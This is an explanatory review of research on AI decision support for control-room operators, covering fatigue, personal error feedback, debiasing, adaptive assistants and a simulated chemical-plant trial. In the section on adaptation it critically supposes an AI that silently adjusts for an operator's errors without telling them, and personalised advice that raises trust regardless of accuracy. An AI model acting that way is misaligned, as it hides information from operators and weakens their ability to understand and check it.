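The log shows a large increase in risk, although the operator's attitude to risk has not changed. Random choices pull every share towards 50%, so an operator who normally takes the low-margin remedy in 80% of cases would take it in 74% at night and appear more cautious. This effect might explain some of the contradictions between experiments.

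The two explanations call for different feedback. An operator who has become bolder can compensate by choosing safer remedies more often, but a shift in either direction does little for one who makes random slips. That operator would do better to recheck each choice before confirming it.

Tired people may also avoid effort. Libedinsky, Massar and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep Deprivation Effects on Monetary Rewards*, ran three experiments with 77 young adults. Sleep loss made participants less willing to work for money but did not change their willingness to wait for it. Inflating balloons also takes some effort, so part of the 32% fall in Killgore's experiment may have come from reluctance to keep pumping. In a control room, the same reluctance could lead an operator to accept the AI's first proposal without testing an alternative in the sandbox, which would appear in the log as over-reliance,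 risk-taking or both.

### Hours on shift

Field studies of health workers resemble a grid operator's twelve-hour shift more closely than experiments on sleepless students do. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019) followed nurses on a Scottish telephone helpline. The longer the nurses had worked since their last break, the more often they arranged for callers to see another health professional the same day. The odds of this cautious decision were 49% higher just before a break than just after the previous one. Researchers dispute how general the effect is, and Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite conclusion in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*.

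Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, studied hand washing in 35 hospitals. The share of required hand washes that staff carried out fell gradually over a twelve-hour shift, by about 8.7 percentage points in total.

The helpline nurses became more cautious and the hospital staff less so, but both groups moved towards the option that took less effort. Referring a caller spares the nurse a difficult judgement, and skipping handwashing saves a minute. If operators do the same, whether they become more or less cautious late in a shift will depend on which option is easiest. With an AI assistant, the easiest option will often be to accept the recommendation on the screen, whether it is safe or risky.

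The timing of the laboratory effects overlaps with night work. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them play a dice game for money. Their choices became riskier, and the effects of sleep loss often appeared after 15 or 20 hours awake. An operator who gets up at 08:00 and works the following night has been awake for 20 hours at 04:00. A run of night shifts may be worse than a single one. Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues describe one study in which several nights of short sleep made people take more risk, while one night without sleep did not.

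All this makes a late-shift effect plausible, but not predictable for any one operator. A company would have to find it in that operator's own decisions.

### Showing people their own errors

The closest test of mirroring is Balla and Setzer's (2026) *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback*. They had 97 students estimate the populations of countries, the lengths of rivers and the heights of mountains. For each question, the students also gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. After 15 questions, 51 students saw a page of feedback and the other 46 saw a page that only invited them to take a break. Everyone then answered 15 new questions.

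The feedback page showed the student's average error in percent, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. A student with an average of +50% had guessed, on average, one and a half times the true value, and would need to multiply the next guess by two-thirds to correct for it. But the average covered all three topics, and a student who overestimated populations might be quite good at mountains, so students had to work out for themselves where the correction applied.

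Balla and Setzer repeated the experiment with 61 students and new topics: distances between cities, calories in food and heights of buildings.

| | First experiment, feedback | First experiment, no feedback | Second experiment, feedback | Second experiment, no feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 51 | 46 | 32 | 29 |
| Average error moved in the right direction | 82% | 54% | 91% | 62% |
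| Answers became more accurate | 65% | 52% | 75% | 45% |

Feedback clearly changed what the students did. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant in the second experiment but not in the first. Across both experiments, 69% of students with feedback became more accurate, compared with 49% of those without it.

Eleven students in the first experiment adjusted their estimates in the right direction without becoming more accurate. Balla and Setzer think the students probably overcorrected. The individual answers support this for five of them, whose population estimates went from a large error in one direction to a large error in the other. One participant reported adding a zero to every river length.

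The feedback page in these experiments also listed the correct answer to each of the 15 questions. A student who learns the lengths of several rivers has a better idea of how long rivers are, with or without a personal error score. Operators already learn from the meters how much a line carried, so the experiments do not show what a summary of their own pattern would add.

Balla and Setzer's results give one reason to show people a pattern instead of correcting it automatically. They took the answers of the students without feedback and adjusted each by that student's earlier average error. This made only 26% of the students more accurate than they had been before the break, or 50% with a separate correction for each topic. The automatic correction was based on only 15 answers, and one or two extreme errors can turn an apparent underestimate into an overestimate. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025),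 in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a trial of another approach, in which the AI's signals to loan underwriters vary with each person's past decisions.

Feedback on where people look has some support too. Balla and Setzer describe an experiment by Król and Król in which 100 students made financial decisions and saw a green or red signal after each one. An algorithm chose the colour from the student's eye movements. The signals changed where the students looked and improved their decisions. This is encouraging for the attention maps that Hamouche and colleagues propose. However, a grid company would first have to identify which eye movements go with good decisions, as the algorithm had done with other students.

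*Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, 2025) presents a way to score how broadly and deeply people reflect before a major life decision. Human coders agreed well enough to make the scores reliable, but nobody has shown that seeing their scores helps people make better decisions. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) notes that few researchers have studied using AI to teach decision skills.

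### Does advice from an AI have a lasting effect?

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested general AI advice about common biases on 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. The advice did not draw on anyone's past decisions. In one scenario of BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport. One route made drivers late 11% of the time and the other 15%. Participants read that they had taken the better route and that the passenger had either caught or missed the flight.

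A missed flight raised the share of people who chose the worse route next time by 32 percentage points among those without AI, and by 10 points among those who had to consult an AI before answering. An operator who reviews past decisions can make the same mistake by giving up a sound remedy because it once ended badly. The AI also reduced the effect of money already spent, from 29 points to 16. But it worsened another bias, which makes people more likely to choose an expensive magazine subscription when a clearly inferior offer appears next to it.

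BIT then took the AI away and gave everyone new problems of the last two kinds. People who had used the AI did no better than people who had not. One short session is a weak test of learning, but this result gives no reason to expect operators to keep a good habit once the prompts stop.

One version of the AI asked people to reflect instead of giving them answers, which is closer to mirroring. It did not significantly reduce the effect of money already spent, but it made people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent when the dilemmas came in a particular order. With the reflective AI, 35% of participants dropped out, compared with 6% of those without AI, so the people who stayed were probably more patient than average.

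### Clinicians who see their own records

Hospitals have given clinicians personal feedback for decades, a practice called audit and feedback. Someone measures how often a clinician follows a professional standard, such as which patients should receive a drug, and shows the clinician the result. *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials, most of them with doctors.

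The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the average, which gives larger trials more weight, was 6.2. At least a quarter of the outcomes did not improve. Many trials combined feedback with something else, most often education, so feedback alone may achieve less. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports that an earlier Cochrane review of 140 trials found a median improvement of 4.3 points.

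In the operator example from the previous section, 9 of 40 late-shift decisions had a low margin. An improvement of 2.7 percentage points would change about one of those 40 decisions, and 6.2 points would change two or three. This operator's log has far too few decisions for the company to tell whether the feedback worked.

The trials also suggest that feedback works better when clinicians see their own results and not just their team's, when it compares them with top performers or a fixed benchmark, and when a respected colleague delivers it with a specific plan for improvement. Comparing clinicians with their peers' average made no significant difference. Clinicians who started from a low level also improved more. These findings come mostly from comparisons between trials that differed in other ways too.

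In the earlier review, giving feedback more than once was associated with larger effects, but in the new one it was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected. This may be because researchers repeat feedback mainly where habits are hard to change, or because clinicians stop reading it. Which explanation is right matters for a mirroring system that runs all year.

### Drivers with warnings and coaching

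Professional drivers, like grid operators, control a technical system in real time and often at night, so they are a closer comparison than doctors. Hickman and Hanowski (2011), in *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors in commercial vehicle operations*, followed drivers at two American trucking companies. Cameras recorded events such as hard braking, and managers later reviewed the videos with the drivers. The rate of these events fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall could have had other causes, such as drivers taking more care because they were being filmed.

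*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) included a comparison group that received no feedback. Warning lights in the cab did not reduce risky driving significantly more than no feedback did, but the lights did reduce it when supervisors also coached drivers using videos of their own behaviour. The coach seems to have mattered more than the live signal, which fits Cochrane's finding about respected colleagues.

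The European project i-DREAMS combined live warnings with personal feedback on a larger scale. *Toolkit for vehicle operator safety* (Lourenço, Carreiras and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator study and road trials in Belgium, Germany, Greece, Portugal and the United Kingdom, with 600 car, bus, truck and rail drivers in total. The system used sensors to estimate how demanding the driving was and how well the driver could cope at that moment. A display warned drivers who were leaving the project's "safety tolerance zone", but the system never braked or steered.

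After each trip, an app showed drivers their scores and gave tips, and it also had goals, badges, a leaderboard and a shop. In the road trials, drivers began with no feedback, then received live warnings, then the app's feedback as well, and finally its game features. Because everyone went through these phases in the same order, any change in the last phase could come from the game, the earlier feedback or weeks of practice with the system. A grid company that tests mirroring could avoid this problem by starting operators at different times, as Wang and Baiocchi propose for trials of decision aids.

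### Training against biases

Trainers can provoke a bias in an exercise and discuss it immediately, rather than waiting for a pattern to appear in someone's work. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had participants play a computer game or watch a video about several common biases. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced biased answers by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced them by at least 19% both times.

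Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing training improves decision making in the field*, then tested whether such training works when nobody mentions biases. They gave 290 graduate students a single session on confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. According to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, 62% of the students had the training before they worked on a business case that secretly measured this bias. The case resembled the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The course timetable determined who had the training first, so the experiment was not fully randomised.

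A larger body of work has found similar results. *Change my mind* (University of Queensland, 2025) reports on a review of 53 studies, with 10,941 participants, that found hands-on practice with feedback reduced biases more than lessons that only explained them.

Training can start right away, because a trainer can give every operator the same 20 cases with known good answers, while a mirroring system has to wait until an operator has made enough comparable decisions. But the training covers biases that most people share, and a particular operator may not have them.

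Feedback may not need to be immediate. Balla and Setzer cite an experiment by Dunbar and colleagues with 411 people from American universities, in which a game meant to reduce biases worked about equally well with instant and delayed feedback. By contrast, Mussi and colleagues had argued that late feedback fails to motivate people. The delays in a game are short, though, so the experiment supports reviews after each shift more than annual reviews.

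### Why feedback can make people worse

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 effects from earlier experiments. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative. They proposed that feedback works less well the more it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves.

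An operator who reads "you are among the most reckless people on your team" will probably think about their reputation, look for reasons the comparison is unfair, or resent the system. A question about what made a particular switching action look safe keeps the operator's attention on the grid. Cochrane's finding that comparisons with top performers help seems to conflict with this, but a top performer, unlike a poor rank, can also provide an example to copy.

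Some designers try to avoid resentment by adapting the feedback's tone to the person. Takahashi, Shibuya and Okada (2026), in *Designing Personalized Feedback Comments for Safety Management Based on Personality and Engagement*, wrote 175 types of safety comment for different personalities and levels of engagement at work. About 150 nurses at a Japanese hospital filled in a questionnaire, and each then read seven comments that matched their answers. The nurses agreed with the content in 80% of ratings, called it helpful for patient safety in 72% and said they intended to keep it in mind at work in 74%.

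The nurses' ratings are evidence that they accepted the comments. Takahashi and colleagues did not measure what the nurses did afterwards or compare the comments with ordinary ones that ignored personality. The comments were also based on how the nurses described themselves, not on how they had made decisions on the ward. An operator could find feedback on real mistakes much less pleasant to read.

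Operators who accept the feedback may still overcorrect. If the operator whose predictions of line load are 4 percentage points too low on average starts adding 10 points, the predictions become 6 points too high, which leads to needless redispatch. The risk is greater when the system overstates the pattern. In the late-shift example, the operator's raw difference was 10.6 points, but the estimate that also used colleagues' data was about 4. An operator who corrected for the larger figure would become more cautious late in a shift than early in it.

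People may also improve the measure without improving their decisions. If a company counts every remedy that could leave a line above 95% of its limit, an operator can spend thousands of euros to get from 95.5% to 94.5%. An operator can also leave a borderline overload for the next shift, which keeps the decision off their record. An operator scored on accurate predictions can wait for the AI's forecast and copy it, which also destroys the information the system was supposed to collect. Prizes and leaderboards like those in the i-DREAMS app give people more reason to game their scores, so a company that wants reliable data would do better not to base pay or promotion on them.

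### Can a tired operator use the feedback?

An operator who receives a message at 04:40 may be least able to use it then. In the dice game, Xu and colleagues found that sleep-deprived students still used positive feedback but had trouble using negative feedback. Brain scans give a possible reason. *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses following risky decisions* reports weaker responses to losses in two brain regions, and the University of Ottawa's *Pulling an all-nighter* describes weaker responses to both wins and losses. A warning that an operator takes too much risk at this hour is also negative feedback, but a clear sentence may affect decisions even when losing money on a throw of the dice does not.

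Outside feedback may also be useful at night, because operators may not notice that they are taking more risk and so would not correct it without help. In the 75-hour experiment, the people without caffeine took more risk, but their answers to a questionnaire about their own risk-taking stayed the same. Operators would still have to make the effort to act on the feedback, and willingness to make an effort fell in Libedinsky and colleagues' experiments.

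Operators who are short of sleep at the end of a night shift may remember less of the feedback they get then. Crowley, Alderman and colleagues combined 39 reports with 1,234 participants and found that sleeping 3 to 6.5 hours instead of a normal night weakened memory formation by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it favours holding the review after a few days off.

Rest reduces tiredness directly, without anyone having to find a personal pattern first. Dai and colleagues found that hospital staff followed the hand-washing rule more often after longer breaks between shifts. Caffeine is a less certain substitute. It prevented the rise in risk-taking in the 75-hour balloon experiment, but *Caffeine effects on risky decision making after 75 hours of sleep deprivation* (2007) suggests that moderate doses may not restore decision-making in a gambling task. Venkatraman told Duke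 Health that improving alertness may not be enough to overcome the bias towards gains.

A second check by a colleague also works when the operator's pattern is unknown, and it can catch random slips as well as excessive risk. Suppose the operator would not have made four of their nine low-margin choices when rested. A colleague who reviews all nine and catches half of those four prevents two bad decisions, about as many as average clinical feedback would if its effect carried over to a control room. But the colleague may be just as tired, and there is no time to ask when a remedy must start within two minutes. Rotation can help in those urgent cases by giving the main desk to someone who started later.

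No study seems to have compared these measures with personal feedback in the same workplace. Feedback can be combined with them, because an operator can use it while rested to make a plan that they only have to follow when tired. For example, an operator might learn on a day shift that their load predictions are usually too low after 03:00. They could then agree with a colleague to have every low-margin switching action after that hour checked if there are at least ten minutes to decide.

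## Should the AI adapt to each operator rather than show them their habits?

Showing operators their habits works only if they then change their behaviour, which is hard in the middle of a night shift. Designers could instead make the AI adapt to each operator. It could propose remedies in the operator's style, learn when the operator needs help, or take over some of the work when the operator is under stress.

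### Advice in the operator's own style

Air traffic controllers usually have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart. One controller might turn an aircraft to pass behind the other, while a colleague would send it in front. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, call the fit between human and machine strategies "strategic conformance". They asked whether controllers would accept more advice from a system that solved conflicts the way the controllers themselves did.

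Earlier software could not guarantee such a match, so the researchers replayed the controllers' own solutions. In *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them at the end of their training, first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. Each conflict came up four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed the exit points so that nobody would recognise it. About three weeks later, the same controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice came from their own earlier solutions, and the rest from colleagues who had solved the same conflict differently but safely.

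The controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice based on their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice based on colleagues'. They also responded faster to advice based on their own solutions, in 4.9 seconds instead of 5.9.

Higher acceptance does not mean that controllers made better decisions. All the advice was workable, so the experiment could not show whether controllers would have caught their own mistakes if the advice had repeated them. Controllers also accepted more advice in heavy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%), a difference almost as large as the one between their own and colleagues' solutions.

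An AI that copies an operator's style could also remove a useful warning. Suppose an operator would choose a bad remedy in 10 of 100 cases. If the AI is also wrong in 10% of cases, but independently of the operator, it will recommend something better in 9 of the operator's 10 bad cases. The disagreement gives the operator a reason to look again. A perfect copy would agree in all 10 and make the operator more confident in each mistake.

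In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn accept that conformance will sometimes reproduce human errors. They also point out that air traffic control often has no agreed best solution, since the shortest route is not always the best, and that the human can then be the best judge. This is a good argument for matching an operator's preferences between equally safe options, but not for copying an operator who regularly underestimates the load on a line.

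Their follow-up experiments, with 14 Swedish controllers, found weaker effects. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, which left almost no room for style to make a difference. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

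The follow-up also examined why controllers in the first experiment had rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. One possible reason is that a controller's style is hard to define. When the Swedish controllers solved the same conflict four times, seven always steered the aircraft they moved first behind the other, four always steered it in front, and three varied. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A system that copies a controller's exact turn may therefore miss that the controller cares about which aircraft passes behind the other.

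Westin and colleagues suggest using high conformance when a control room introduces a new tool. Once operators trust it, the system could gradually move away from their habits and towards better solutions. This could help operators accept good advice they might at first have doubted, but Westin also warns that personalised systems can raise trust regardless of how well they perform. If operators came to trust the tool because it agreed with them, that trust would be a poor basis for judging its later, different advice. Operators should at least know when the system stops imitating them.

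Personal styles also complicate handovers. A controller who takes over a sector needs to understand what the previous one was doing and why, which is easier if everyone works in a similar way.

### Learning when and how much to help

An AI can also adapt the amount of help it gives. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a program to choose what kind of help a person should get with each question (*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Participants read about a fictional person's health and goals and picked the better of two sets of exercises. A simulated AI gave the right answer about three times out of four.

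The program first describes the situation, which researchers call the state. It consists of

- whether the participant enjoys demanding thinking, according to a short questionnaire
- which of four topics decides the question, such as safety or a medical condition
- whether the AI's answer is right
- how well the participant has done on that topic so far
- how well the participant did on three questions at the start.

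The topic has four possible values and everything else has two, which makes 64 states. In each state, the program can take one of four actions: give no help, show an explanation without a recommendation, show both, or show both only if the participant clicks a button. It then receives a reward,

r = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d,

where p is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly and d is 1 if the participant later answers a question on the same topic correctly without help. With λ = 0 the program cares only about accuracy now, and with λ = 1 only about learning.

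The researchers trained the program on recorded answers from 142 people who had received different kinds of help. It keeps a value Q for each combination of state s and action a, and updates it after every recorded answer:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Here α is the size of the correction, s′ is the next state, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. To optimise accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0. Q then estimates how often people in that state answered correctly after that kind of help, and the program picks the kind of help with the highest estimate.

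They tested the result in two online experiments with 316 and 964 participants. The table shows the share of correct answers while help was available. Its figures come from a later version of the paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

| | First experiment, enjoy demanding thinking more | First experiment, enjoy it less | Second experiment, enjoy it more | Second experiment, enjoy it less |
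| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help chosen for accuracy | 75% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Help chosen for learning | 66% | 68% | 67% | 68% |
| Always a recommendation and explanation | 67% | 65% | 69% | 67% |
| AI alone | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

In both experiments, both kinds of people did better with help chosen for accuracy than with the standard design. One group in each experiment also did significantly better than the AI alone, which human-AI pairs often fail to do.

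But the program had information that no control room could give it, namely whether the AI was right. Harvard SEAS's *AI Recommendations*, a press release from Harvard's engineering school, describes a system that takes account of how confident the AI is. In the experiments, the researchers replaced that confidence with the true answer, a simplification that they call unrealistic. The program gained mainly by withholding wrong advice. Because each question had only two options, a system with the true answer could have recommended the other option whenever the AI was wrong and been right every time.

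A real system would need an error detector like those used for uncertainty alerts. In the earlier example, about 84% of the flagged recommendations were right, so withholding them all would hide a lot of good advice. In the first experiment, participants who enjoy demanding thinking were right about 59% of the time without help, so someone with that accuracy would do better to follow the flagged advice. An alert at least lets the operator see the recommendation and judge it.

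Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, among people who get less enjoyment from demanding thinking, those whose help the program had chosen to promote learning later answered 66% of questions correctly on their own, compared with 56% for those whose help it had chosen to promote accuracy. The second experiment found no such difference. In that experiment, among people who enjoy such thinking less, those who always saw explanations without recommendations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

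In the training data, when help was available, people who enjoy demanding thinking clicked the button for it 52% of the time and the others 21%. Operators may differ as much in how often they open a sandbox.

The program adapts less to individuals than the word "personalised" suggests. The 142 people answered 24 assisted questions each, or 3,408 in total, which averages about 13 answers for each combination of the 64 states and four actions. One operator would take a long time to provide that much data, so the program pooled everyone's answers and sorted people into two personality groups. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents a more individual tool, Modiste, which starts with no information about a person and learns which form of support suits them. Such a tool has to try out different kinds of help, and on a live grid some of those trials would come at a bad moment.

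Buçinca and colleagues tested one harmless task with online participants, but they expect the results to apply to experts. They warn that employers could misuse data on workers' skill or motivation to think, and argue that users should choose both the system's goal and the data it may use about them. If a manager chose λ, the program could favor fast, accurate decisions for years while operators learned little.

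### Responding to stress and workload

AI4REALNET's Human Assessment Module assesses an operator from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. One algorithm estimates cognitive performance as a number, another classifies the level of stress, and both use models fitted to the individual. The results are meant to help set how much the AI does on its own, without the operator having to answer any questions. The developers believe that this will increase trust and acceptance, but their description includes no accuracy figures or test of that belief.

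Heart rate is an ambiguous signal because coffee, a flight of stairs or bad news from home can change it, and a stressed operator may still be deciding well. The AI could also be causing the stress. If an operator is struggling to understand what the AI just did, giving the AI more control would make things worse.

The European project CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) went further and tested a complete prototype for air traffic control. The prototype predicts traffic, upcoming tasks, and the controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. If it expects a problem, it proposes handing some flights to AI. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that reliable AI assistants will exist and that the law allows controllers' mental states to be assessed in real time.

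*Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* (Klein Obbink, Vlasblom and colleagues, 2025) presents fourteen strategies for adapting the system, based on earlier research and expert interviews. The prototype used only a simple one, which divides flights between the controller and the AI. At the low level of autonomy, the controller has to approve each proposal. At the high level, the system assigns flights to the AI automatically, and the controller can take them back.

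*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports the final test, in which four controllers handled simulated traffic in Madrid over five days in March 2025. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another and had two sudden peaks in a third. The project team judged that scalp sensors measuring brain activity reliably assessed the controllers' workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. Predicting these states was harder. Predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little.

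With CODA, the controllers were more vigilant and less stressed and tired, and there were fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Their mental workload did not change significantly, although preventing peaks in workload was a main purpose of the system. Bonelli attributes this partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to having to monitor the flights the AI was managing, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Bonelli does not report the sizes of these effects, and four controllers are too few to show how others would respond.

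Adaptive systems can also repeatedly take over tasks and hand them back. Suppose the AI takes over five flights when a controller's stress score passes 70 and returns them when it drops below 70. The takeover lowers the score to 65, the flights come back, and the score rises again. Each time the flights come back, the controller has to work out again where those five aircraft are going. Designers can reduce this problem by having the AI return flights only when the score is below, say, 50 and the controller agrees.

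Adaptive support can also use triggers other than body sensors. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) studied a trigger based on controllers' decisions in a simplified air traffic task. Other systems could predict performance from control-room logs.

### Less effort, but less predictable

The main advantage of adaptation is that it requires little effort from the operator. An adaptive system can help even if the operator is too tired or busy to act on feedback.

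Adapting to each operator makes the AI harder to predict. An operator who tests it in a sandbox while calm may learn how it behaves with a calm operator. During a stressful night it could offer different help or take over more of the work, and what the operator learned would no longer apply. Two colleagues could also get different advice about the same overload and waste time working out why.

Adaptation can also hide a weakness. Suppose an operator's predictions of line load are 4 percentage points too low on average, and the AI plans for loads 4 points higher than the operator expects without telling them. The results look fine, so the operator has no reason to improve, and when the AI is unavailable, the error goes uncorrected. If the operator does improve and the system doesn't detect it, the AI will keep correcting for an error that no longer exists and order unnecessary redispatch.

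Adapting to an operator also requires identifying their patterns, so it is limited by the same shortage of data as showing them those patterns. But operators can dispute a pattern they are shown, while an adaptive system may act on a wrong one for months before anyone notices.

No experiment seems to have compared adapting to operators with showing them their habits in the same control room, so the choice has to rest on what each approach requires. Adaptation suits sudden peaks in work, when operators have no time to reflect, provided that they can easily see and undo the change. Handing over a few routine flights meets that condition better than silently changing which remedies appear on the screen. Advice in the operator's own style makes sense when several remedies are about equally good, but not when the AI is supposed to catch the operator's mistakes.

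Showing operators their habits is better than adapting to them when the company can measure a habit well and the operator has time to work on it, as with errors in predicting load. It is also better when operators must be able to work without the AI, or when people disagree about whether a habit is a fault. An operator who is shown that they always keep a large reserve can defend the practice, whereas an adaptive system might work around it.

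The AI can both adapt to operators and show them their habits if operators choose the adaptation themselves. After seeing that their predictions are too low at night, an operator could ask the AI to show a second forecast, 4 points higher, beside the usual one after 03:00. The operator doesn't have to set anything up during the night shift and can see exactly what has changed. Every few months, the operator could predict loads in sandbox cases without the second forecast to find out whether they still need it.

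## What happened when whole interfaces were tested with operators?

Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere ran one of the tests that come closest to covering a complete AI-assisted control interface, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most participants were students, and the interface had no exploration sandbox or feedback on personal decision patterns. But participants had to handle alarms, written procedures and AI advice at the same time, a combination that experiments on single features leave out.

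### Four versions of a chemical plant control room

For *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed results from 87. The participants were 25 years old on average. Each had about an hour of training and then an hour to handle three faults. Four groups of 21 to 23 people used different versions of the interface.

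| | Alarms | Written procedures | AI advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | All one colour | On paper | No |
| Group 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| Group 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| Group 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The AI combined two models. The first, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, detected a fault early and selected the relevant steps. The second, a reinforcement learning agent, calculated the exact setting for a valve or cooler. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safeguard in which the first model also gives a range for each setting. If the agent's value falls outside that range, the operator sees only the range. This resembles an uncertainty alert, except that the operator has to notice that the exact setting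 is missing.

In the first fault, the pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and participants had to regulate the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so participants had to keep the reactor stable until a field worker fixed it.

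With AI advice, group 4 reacted and recovered sooner than group 3 in the first two faults and had fewer alarms. In the second fault, its settings were also more accurate and the consequences were less serious. But the share of people who failed did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the three faults.

In the third fault, the AI made no clear difference to the outcome, but colouring the alarms helped. Significantly fewer people failed in group 2 than in group 1. Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's chance of success in that fault with two statistical models, which gave conflicting results about the AI's effect.

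| Estimated chance of success, third fault | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The models' results probably differ because the models treat the groups differently. The logistic regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so it tends to show steady improvement from group 1 to group 4 even if the real results went up and down. The Bayesian network can estimate each group separately and is probably closer to what happened. Even so, the gap between 36% and 31% is about one person in a group of 21.

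The AI's advice was also harder to follow during the third fault. Abbas and colleagues show in the published version of their study that the recommended cooling setting kept rising and falling, so participants had to adjust it constantly while alarms kept coming in. An agent that can change a setting every few seconds may find a good strategy that a person cannot carry out. All participants faced the faults in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results for the last one.

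### Workload, awareness and ignored advice

Abbas and colleagues compared groups with and without AI advice, 47 people in total. Participants with the advice reported a lower workload. The paper contradicts itself on situation awareness, which it reports as lower with the AI in the detailed results and discussion but higher in the abstract and conclusion. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report better performance and a lower workload, but warn that awareness may fall as people come to depend on the system.

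Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures, which would fit a loss of awareness. This saves time if the suggestions are right. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's advice as optimal throughout, so their experiment could not show whether participants would have caught a mistake.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read the full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The AI's steps were a shortened version of the procedure, so a missing step could easily look like a conflict.

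Ordinary design flaws mattered too. One participant trying to close a window shut down the plant instead because both buttons were blue. During the third fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. An uncertainty alert would have had to compete with those alarms for their attention.

### Predicting who will fail

Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict from the computer logs which participants would fail. They used a hidden Markov model, which represents a situation as moving between a few states that can't be observed directly, and infers the current state from recorded data. The data here were plant measurements, alarms and the participant's actions, such as opening a procedure or switching a control to manual. One of the model's three hidden states was associated with failure.

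The model predicted failure in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy. The published version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2025), repeats the figure in its abstract but omits that it applies only to that fault.

The figure is less impressive than it looks. The Bayesian network estimates that about two-thirds of these participants failed in the third fault, so predicting failure for everyone would be right about two-thirds of the time. Abbas and colleagues do not describe testing the model on people whose data were not used to build it. And because the model used plant measurements, it may have detected a reactor close to its temperature limit, which is likely to overheat whoever is at the controls, rather than an operator who was struggling.

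Amazu and colleagues' Bayesian network has a similar problem. It was right in 89.5% of cases, compared with 72% for always predicting success. But its strongest predictor was the total number of alarms over the whole run, which in a real control room would be known too late to help anyone.

No participant received a warning based on these predictions, and nobody took over any of the participants' work, so even perfect predictions would not show that a system can help. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a future system could warn the operator, inform a supervisor or offer to automate the recovery. Each of these could also do harm, for example by adding another message when the operator already has too many.

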